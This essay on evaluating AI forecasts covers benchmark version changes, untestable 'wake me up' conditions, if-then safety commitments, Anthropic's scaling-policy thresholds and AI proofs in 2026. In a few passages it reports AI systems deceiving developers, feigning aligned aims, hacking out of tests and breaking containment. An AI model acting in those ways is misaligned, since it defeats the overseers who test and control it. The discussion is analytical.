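When the decisive data are private, a milestone can still work if it names a judge who has access to them. Outsiders then have to trust the judge, but that is better than relying on what the company publishes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". One indicator in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation, and Anthropic wrote there that it had plausibly passed 2. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found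 most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

No public evidence shows that the December step, full automation of research engineering, has happened. In June, Anthropic wrote that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration is far below what Greenblatt's timeline implies for a company on the verge of powerful AI. December is not over and unreleased models may be stronger, but this step has very probably failed.

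Overall, AI progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected and slower than the timeline he built for Anthropic. He had said in advance that in this case he would move his own forecast earlier and suggest that Anthropic move its forecast later, depending on the details. The prediction of powerful AI remains open until July 2027.

### When the measuring instrument changes

A well-written milestone can still become unusable if the test it relies on changes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. It argues that a benchmark score depends on the model and also on the version of the test, the prompts and software around the model, the computing budget and the scoring method. A forecast that names only the benchmark leaves all of these free to change.

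METR's time horizon is an example. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its tests, and found this relationship:

log₂(new horizon) = constant + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

The slope is 1.206, but it would be 1 if a simple correction could convert old results into new ones. At this slope, a model whose horizon is twice another's on the old version has 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. A trend that doubles every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only seven models, and the 95% interval on the slope corresponds to a doubling time of 5.0 to 6.9 months. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope ranges from about 1 to 2 depending on the scale used, so there is no agreed way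 to convert a forecast about the old exam into one about the new.

Forecasters can't easily escape the problem by checking another source, because 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's audit come from METR's time horizon programme. (Costa chose the systems by hand, so the share in all published data may differ.)

A test can also lack tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview was near the upper limit of what METR could measure. Its result of "at least 16 hours" settles an eight-hour milestone but not a 24-hour one. Greenblatt's June step required a reading of 160 hours, which METR's tests could not have produced that month however capable the models were. He had warned in a footnote that METR's tasks might stop being meaningful by the end of 2026.

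Better AI can even make a test harder to run. METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial of developers working with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that some developers stayed away and others held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. Lower pay may also have contributed. The trial missed the work where AI probably helped most, so its estimate of the speedup was likely too low. A forecaster who had written "the METR trial will show that AI doubles developers' speed" could have been judged wrong because developers found AI too useful to give up.

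Forecasters can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what happens if the test changes. The eight-hour milestone from April 2025 could have specified version 1.0 of METR's tests and the 50% success rate. If METR replaced that version, a named judge would use the new one only after METR had run several of the older models on it, and would adjust the threshold by the difference between their results on the two versions. A result reported as "at least" some number of hours would count if that number was eight or more. If METR stopped publishing results, the judge would decide from the best comparable test or declare the question void.

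## When does "wake me up when AI can do X" become impossible to test?

People who doubt that AI will soon change much sometimes say "wake me up when AI can do X". The speaker names a milestone but usually leaves out the date, the probability and what they will do when AI reaches it. Some also pick an X that nobody could observe in time. News can never prove such a remark wrong, so the speaker can't use it to correct their view.

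### How the condition fails

Often nobody has defined X. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The later "coffee test" requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. A chatbot could read Shakespeare and tell a joke but not make the coffee, so two people waiting for AGI may be waiting for different things.

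A precise date doesn't fix this. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* predicts that on that day AGI will not exist and "will still not be imminent". If AGI then arrives in 2033, the forecaster and a critic can still disagree about whether it was imminent in 2030.

X can also be clear but come too late. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a public bet about AI progress that included feats such as Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. A reader replied that some of these require more than AGI. If so, anyone who waited for them before preparing for AGI would start only after it had arrived. This isn't a problem for the bet, which only has to settle who was right.

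Economic growth has a similar problem because it lags well behind progress in AI. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' announcements of AGI and said that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. That is a good test of whether AI has transformed the economy, and a company would find it hard to game. But firms have to adopt AI and reorganise around it before output rises, and statisticians then need months to measure the result. Waiting for mass unemployment is even worse for anyone who hopes to prepare for it.

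Sometimes X happens and nothing follows, because nobody said in advance what should happen next. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives the example of AI that appears deceptive or only pretends to share its developers' aims. In 2020, people worried about AI might well have agreed that such behaviour would justify a pause. AI models have since shown it, or come close, and development has continued. The post proposes that companies now act as if they had made that commitment back then, and pause until safety researchers agree on what to do. But anyone who words the commitment today already knows what AI went on to do, so hindsight bias could easily shape it.

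Finally, people can replace X with another milestone once AI achieves it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, later won games against the world champion, and Hofstadter concluded that chess needs less thought than he had believed.

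Replacing X can be reasonable, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". We don't know in advance how hard a task is for a machine, and the first impressive feats AI achieves will tend to be those whose difficulty we most overestimated. So Deep Blue's victory taught us something about AI, but more about how hard chess is for a machine. I think this is right, but it justifies replacing X only for someone who admits that the original expectation failed. Someone who has already replaced X four times should also start to doubt their fifth choice.

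### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

The essay's main argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students alone in the room reacted 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look foolish by panicking, so they stay calm while watching each other, and their calm reassures the others.

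A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. There would be signs that it was coming, but people could always dispute what those signs meant until an AGI was actually running.

People who say they will act later are therefore waiting for an unspecified signal that will not come. According to Yudkowsky, leading scientists were waiting until they could see how to build AGI, until their own work stopped feeling difficult, or until an AI impressed them in conversation. He expected all three to come too late.

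He also offered a check for people who say the timing of AGI is too uncertain to act on. They imagine that everyone else shares their forecast, such as a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and agrees that it is right to start preparing. If preparing then feels much easier, uncertainty about the timing was not what held them back.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, AI scored 50% to 60% on them, and this panellist was confident that it would not reach 80% or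 90%.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of progress, because someone who knows what AI can't do in ten years should easily be able to name something it can't do in two. However, the Winograd answer shows that sceptics can make a correct, testable forecast when pressed. One system reached about 70% soon afterwards, but scores of around 90% came only in 2019, after the two years had ended.

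The essay's historical cases are weaker. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. These cases show that insiders can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough. But Yudkowsky picked them from breakthroughs that happened, so we can't use them to estimate how often a forecast of "fifty years" is right.

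### Which signals have moved people since 2022?

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was the essay's first serious test. Yudkowsky had written that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation, but few people called it an AGI.

Recent AI progress also changed minds. Hofstadter, whom *AGI skepticism* quotes as doubting that human-level AI would come "in the next couple of centuries", said in 2023 that it had overturned some of his core beliefs and frightened him. In the 2016 survey that Yudkowsky cited, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by about 2060. The date was much the same in a 2022 survey, but moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT.

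Governments and companies reacted within about a year. Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, and 29 countries signed a declaration expressing particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. AI companies published their first policies on dangerous capabilities late that year.

So some signals do get people to act. People also obey real fire alarms partly because schools and employers have drilled them to, which suggests that a government could create an alarm by choosing a somewhat arbitrary sign and rehearsing the response.

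The events of autumn 2026 fit the essay better. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of recklessly rushing to build self-improving AI. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that industry leaders were urging coordinated slowdowns and that legislators wanted to suspend AI progress until federal oversight existed. Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) described an industry increasingly alarmed but struggling to turn its warnings into action.

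Then, in November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz says this moved many people towards earlier dates for AGI, which surprised him. People inside the companies had been saying the same thing for months, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If Yudkowsky is right, we should expect this reaction. METR's report added some evidence, but it also came from a respected outsider and everyone saw it at once, so it became safer to say aloud what the earlier evidence already suggested.

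The essay predicts that no sign before AGI will be so clear that everyone agrees on it and acts, and so far none has been. It also predicts that people will stay in roughly the same state of uncertainty until very near the end. The surveys count against that, unless AGI is now very close. Yudkowsky also wrote that any general panic would be a coincidence based on terrible reasoning. A reader who accepts this can dismiss any alarm, so this part of the essay has the same fault as the remarks it criticises.

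### When AGI is always two years away

People who expect AGI soon can make their view just as hard to test if they keep moving the date and remain as confident as before. In April 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2026, he said it might happen by the end of that year, and by 2027 at the latest. The first forecast had a date, and by Musk's own later account it failed.

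Moving the date is not always a mistake. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls on average, however long they have been rolling. Similarly, if AGI had the same chance of arriving each month, a forecaster could say "probably within two years" every year and be consistent.

But the delay is still evidence against a forecast that always puts the median two years away. Under that forecast, the chance of six years without AGI is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. If the median is always 20 years away, the chance is (1/2)^0.3, or about 81%. Six years without AGI are about 6.5 times as likely under the second forecast. Someone who has said "two years" since 2020 can keep the view but should be much less sure of it.

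### A condition that can wake someone up

The repair is the same for both sides. The condition needs a threshold, a date, a probability and a stated response, along with the other parts of a milestone, such as a judge. For example:

> By the end of 2027, METR will estimate that some AI model has a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours. The sceptic gives this a 10% chance and the believer 80%. If it happens, the sceptic will stop planning on the assumption that AGI is decades away. If it doesn't, the believer will move their median date for AGI at least two years later.

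The response is the part that people most often omit, and writing it down is a useful check on X. If the sceptic can't think of anything they would do differently at 160 hours, they aren't really waiting for 160 hours. The probability matters because the sceptic has not ruled the event out. (A bet adds a cost to being wrong.)

### If-then commitments

Policymakers and AI companies have their own version of this repair, called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Once a model has some dangerous capability X, which he calls a tripwire, its developer must have safeguards Y ready or delay its work until they are.

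Karnofsky's main example is an AI whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise. Once a model can do this, the company may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that can't meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

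Nobody can run the real experiment, so evaluators use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may not be close to it. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, in which the company acts when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

An if-then commitment doesn't need a date. Someone who expects the capability next year can accept it, and so can someone who thinks the capability will never arrive, because they expect the commitment to require little more than testing. Since the commitment is compatible with both forecasts, it doesn't test either one until both people add dates and probabilities.

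In December 2024, Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest in such commitments among industry leaders and governments. But he had also warned that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep the risks low, because companies would be racing towards large commercial opportunities and early commitments might need an escape clause in case a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which would apply the idea to governments, objected that countries would race to the brink and hope they could stop there. The buffer is the best answer to this objection, if somebody is willing to use it.

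The promised response can also change before its condition is met. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By September 2026, The Straits Times reported, Anthropic had removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks.

The "if" has also changed. According to Anthropic's log of changes, one threshold in an earlier version was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The nearest equivalent in the July 2026 version is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The new standard is harder to meet, though there may be good reasons for the change.

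### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

The July 2026 policy also includes a threshold for the pace of progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline pace. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

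Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the weeks before it sold shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | It warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It says it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it has missed an acceleration before |
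| November 6 | Cotra, working from public evidence, judges that Anthropic has already crossed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic says that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

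A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores lag behind research. By the time a faster trend is visible, the work that produced it is already done. A company that waited for proof would apply its safety measures one or more generations of models too late.

However, outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a measurement. As Zinner points out, the filing gives no size or date for the expected acceleration and doesn't name the models expected to produce it. The material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment also included forecasts for future models. Without these details, no one could show the forecast to be wrong, because if progress slowed in 2027, Anthropic could say that the acceleration had not come yet.

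Anthropic's planned response is also modest. It plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

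Separately, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wholly inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches dangerous levels. The waiting periods would then add at most 84 days.

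Anthropic wrote the threshold, held the evidence, decided when the threshold had been met and chose what would follow. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* had pointed out a conflict of interest in an earlier version of the policy. The chief executive, who helps decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, has a huge incentive to deploy it. Anthropic did declare the threshold met, but Zinner found the declaration only in the securities filing, not in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so the risk of a lawsuit may have prompted the statement as much as the policy did.

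An outside judge would make such decisions easier to trust, but might not have made this one any sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's private report also called this plausible, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Both organisations would therefore have acted in July under a rule that required only a plausible crossing, but not under one that required a probable crossing. The choice between these standards of proof would have changed the date by almost four months, so a commitment should specify the standard as well as the judge.

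## Would the earlier self have taken today's news for the predicted outcome?

The earlier-self test is most useful when a forecast had no rule for judging it, or had one that didn't capture what the forecaster meant. The answer is partly a guess about what the forecaster used to think, so a careless test will mostly reflect what they believe now.

### How to run the test

1. Fix the date of the forecast. The earlier self knows what the forecaster knew on that day and nothing more.
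2. Recover what the forecaster wrote or said at the time, including messages, comments and recordings. If nothing survives, note that the verdict rests on memory.
3. Describe today's systems in words the earlier self would understand. Nobody in 2020 had heard of Claude or of a 50% time horizon, so the description should explain what a system did and how long a person would have needed.
4. Include the failures, how much people helped, and how many attempts it took.
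5. Write down the verdict before looking for reasons why the news might not count.

The failures in the fourth step are things the earlier self would have wanted to know before answering. The step can look like an invitation to make excuses, but an excuse is a reason someone finds after the verdict for why the feat never mattered.

A forecaster can also ask what else their earlier self would have expected to be true in a world with this news. The answer shows which links between events they took for granted, whereas Heuer's questions test how sure they were.

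### The mathematics of 2026, as seen from 2020

AI's mathematical results suit the test well because mathematicians had stated the problems long before and computers can check many of the answers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes most of these results. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

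On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results, and Williams counts 706. The counts probably differ because several manuscripts can deal with one problem.

Then, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

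Few AI milestones have been resolved as clearly as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody could dispute afterwards what Alpöge had to prove. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checking programs in different programming languages accepted the proof.

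The proof surprised even people who had followed the year's news. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. Before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis. A forecaster in 2020 would have been at least as surprised, but the test is about how they would have interpreted the news.

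Suppose that in 2020 someone gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and wrote that a machine's solution of a Millennium problem would be an unmistakable sign of it. We could send back this description:

> A company's program has proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a brilliant mathematician guiding it for months. The proof is too long for anyone to read, but several independent programs have checked every step. People gave another company's program about 4,000 open problems, and it has settled hundreds of them, most from a single written request. When one company's researchers give programs like these tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the programs finish slightly under half of them. Most office workers still have their jobs.

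After the first sentence, this forecaster would probably say that human-level AI had arrived, but the rest would puzzle them. They would probably accept that AI could now find proofs as well as the best mathematicians, deny that it could replace a typical office worker, and admit they had never imagined AI having one ability without the other.

That forecaster is invented, but some real people left usable records. In December 2023, Mark Srednicki commented on Aaronson's post *On being wrong about AI* that he had seen nothing to suggest human-level AI was anywhere close, and that ChatGPT hadn't even learned to multiply. His benchmark was an AI that could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem when given only the elementary facts it needs. The theorem describes how common primes are among large numbers, and after first proving it, mathematicians took about 50 years to find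 the elementary proof.

Srednicki's benchmark, taken literally, is almost impossible to apply to today's leading models because the proof is in their training data. He presumably wanted to know whether AI could find deep mathematics that was not in its training data, and no proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was available before October. If he had seen the new proof in December 2023, he would very probably have said that AI had passed. He offered the benchmark as a sign that human-level AI was close, so his earlier self should now think it is.

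### What Aaronson, Cowen and Patel concluded

In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Eliezer Yudkowsky on a podcast that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. When critics brought this up in 2023, he agreed that he had been wrong.

Aaronson defended himself by saying that almost nobody had foreseen how far neural networks would go, that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that would have let him predict it, and that Yudkowsky had expected a different route. But he didn't use this to argue that his forecast had been fine. He had changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw the evidence, and had taken a job at OpenAI to work on safety.

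Aaronson meant "thousands of years" to express total uncertainty. In practice it worked as a forecast that little would change, because he demanded proof only from people who expected something dramatic. He concludes that ignorance about the future is no reason to assume it will look like the present.

In September 2026, Aaronson applied the test to his whole profession in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He recalls that 20 years earlier, he and his colleagues would say the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites, or solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium ones. He writes that these things have now happened, and he has no patience with people who respond by naming whatever AI will do next year.

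This is weaker evidence than the podcast, because Aaronson quotes no document from the time and the signs he remembers match the news of 2026 very closely. If his colleagues also named signs that haven't appeared, such as robots that do the housework, he may have forgotten them.

A more recent record is safer to use. Willison (2025) preserved a passage from September 2025 in which Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper, "at least if you want it to be correct and good". OpenAI's manuscripts appeared about a year later. The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, so it is very likely correct, but whether it is good is less clear. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career and is married to Aaronson, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

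The economist Tyler Cowen ran the shortest version of the test on April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. He declared the model AGI and, in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), told readers to try it on lots of questions and then ask themselves, "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" This is a good question, but Cowen didn't quote anything he had written earlier about what AGI would be like.

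The next day, in a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen conceded that o3 made mistakes and that quite simple questions could trick it, but insisted that it beat people on a vast range of topics. A critic replied in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* that a 3% score on visual puzzles meant to be new to the model showed far less than human-level general intelligence, but that a human-level score would not have shown that o3 had it. This is fair if solving such puzzles is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, and the critic said so before any model had done well on them.

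Cowen had also written that AGI was "not much of a social event per se" and that people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. The lack of an economic upheaval since then is therefore not evidence against his verdict, though it would be if he had expected AGI to transform the economy within a year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did expect large economic effects. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) writes that if someone had shown him Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, in 2020, he "would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work". AI had overcome what he once considered the last obstacles to AGI: general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. But he estimated that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year.

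Patel concluded that jobs involve more than he had realised. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do that would be easy. But Patel argues that a human assistant would pick up the skill on the job, whereas the AI would need training for that laboratory's slides, and then more training for the next small task.

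Patel is also relying on memory for his account of 2020, and he cites no forecast from that year. Still, hindsight bias would tend to make him remember having had doubts all along, and that is not what he reports.

### Chess, conversation and the moving goalposts

Patel defends moving the goalposts, at least sometimes. Scott Alexander is more troubled by the habit. His Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, reviews the standards people had set for real intelligence. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine could count as thinking if it could pass for a person in written conversation. In the 1970s, some scientists proposed beating people at chess. Later standards were common-sense puzzles about pronouns, then poetry, original proofs and hard scientific problems.

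Each time AI succeeded or came close, people looked at how it had done so and were no longer impressed. To them, Deep Blue had only searched through chess moves, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was "just mechanical". Their standard for what made an AI dangerous shifted too. Alexander writes that in 2010, a dangerous AI was one that would lie to its users, do things its creators didn't want, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI had done all of this in some form, and hardly anyone was afraid.

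Alexander gives three explanations and accepts them all. It may be easier than people thought to imitate intelligence without having it. People may be too proud ever to count a machine as intelligent. The explanation he finds most convincing is that intelligence may always consist of parts that look unintelligent up close. He also notices that any single advance tends to look like a mere trick, but that dismissing the whole series looks like a blameworthy refusal to admit that AI has progressed. It is therefore better to show the earlier self several years of results together.

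AI passed the Turing test as quietly as Alexander had expected. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. Whether this meets Turing's standard depends on the conversation the earlier self had in mind. Someone who in 2010 pictured a panel of experts asking questions for hours would want to know who the judges were and how long they had.

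In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, about 2023), Steve Newman explains why moving the goalposts can be reasonable. We discover how large some problems are only by solving parts of them. Engineers had to get driverless cars onto real roads to learn that people would put traffic cones on the bonnets to confuse the cars, or that a car might drive into wet concrete.

Newman makes the same point about chess, the game that had misled Hofstadter. He argues that a few years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have said that doing very well in a high-school biology exam required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 did it with shallow reasoning and vast knowledge.

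Replacing the chess standard was also useful because the term "artificial general intelligence" made explicit the breadth that the old standard had left out. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the term became popular with researchers who thought projects such as Deep Blue had made their field too narrow.

But people could make Newman's argument after every success. If each success only shows that the task was easier than we thought, no success can ever show that AI has become more capable. Newman partly avoided this problem by writing down what the tasks AI succeeded at in 2023 had in common. A qualified person could do each one in a few minutes, without knowing the context or going back to revise. He warned against assuming that AI would soon manage large, open-ended creative work, and he was thinking of AGI as decades away rather than years.

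The Riemann proof took months of repeated attempts, so it isn't one of the quick tasks on Newman's list. An expert guided the work, so it only partly closes the gap he described. Still, in 2023 Newman would probably have counted it as the kind of progress he did not expect soon, and it should make him less confident that AGI is decades away.

Someone can also introduce a new test without changing the standard. gus1365199 points out in *Summits and Goalposts* that François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet has since changed the puzzles but not the definition they are meant to test. Models came close to human level on the second version of his test in about a year, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the third, which came out in March 2026.

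People also redefine predicted outcomes in ways that make them easier to reach. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* traces how the meaning of AGI has changed. In the early 2000s, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, wanted a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems unknown when its makers built it. A later description from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, requires only a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". A company that hopes to announce AGI has an obvious motive to prefer the easier definition.

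### Has human-level AI already arrived?

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached general intelligence. In Johnson's summary, they say critics often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. No person knows everything, avoids all mistakes or masters every field, so they think we shouldn't demand this of a machine. They also say general intelligence doesn't require a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

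They proposed three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that the leading models had already reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on less evidence than this.

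Belkin had not expected such progress. In a comment on Aaronson's 2023 post, he recalled that in 2010 the theory of machine learning seemed to rule it out with any methods in the foreseeable future, and that radically new methods might have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. He concluded that researchers had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. Patel, by contrast, concluded that there was more to intelligence than he had thought.

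Patel and the *Nature* paper differ largely because they define AGI differently. Patel defines it as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The *Nature* paper treats profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of its definition. People using the two definitions could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the *Nature* article weakens the term AGI. Earlier definitions, they say, required robust performance in unfamiliar situations, which high benchmark scores don't establish. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. They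 also think current AI lacks persistent goals, reasoning over long tasks, and independence from the people who set its tasks and correct its results.

They are right that Goertzel's definition was more demanding, but Turing's was easier to meet, and Turing wrote half a century earlier. A whole field has no single earlier self, so each side can find a predecessor who agrees with it. The test works much better on one person with a written record.

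The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind* (2026). He says that we already have a sufficient explanation of what language models do, because we know they work by predicting the next piece of text. In his view, showing that an AI is generally intelligent would require behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain. Like some "wake me up" remarks, this sets a condition that nothing could satisfy. Engineers will know the basic operating principle of any AI they build, so even one that did every human job perfectly could fail to meet it. Bergen replies that knowing how to build these systems hasn't told us why they succeed.

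### How to tell revision from evasion

If a feat happens and its expected consequences don't, the forecaster was wrong to assume that the feat would bring them. An honest forecaster admits this, states a new standard and dates it. A forecaster who claims that the feat never mattered, or leaves the new standard vague enough to replace again, is evading the evidence.

Checking only the final outcome can hide the mistake. Suppose our forecaster from 2020 gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026. They thought no weaker AI could automate half of knowledge work, and gave a 90% chance that one this strong would have done so by the same date. Together these imply a 9% chance of such automation by the end of 2026:

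0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

If the automation doesn't happen, that forecast has a Brier score of about 0.01, which is excellent. But the forecast about mathematics scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and so does the assumed link, (0.90 − 0)². The forecaster badly underestimated AI's mathematics and badly overestimated what would come with it, and the two errors cancelled out. They would learn this only by scoring the parts separately. An honest note might read:

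> December 2026. In 2020 I thought that an AI able to solve a Millennium problem would also be doing half of all knowledge work. I was wrong about the connection, because AI has now helped to solve two and still does less than half of that work. From today I will count AI as human-level when it can hold at least 10 of 20 randomly drawn remote office jobs for three months each, with no more help than a new employee gets. I give this a 40% chance by the end of 2029.

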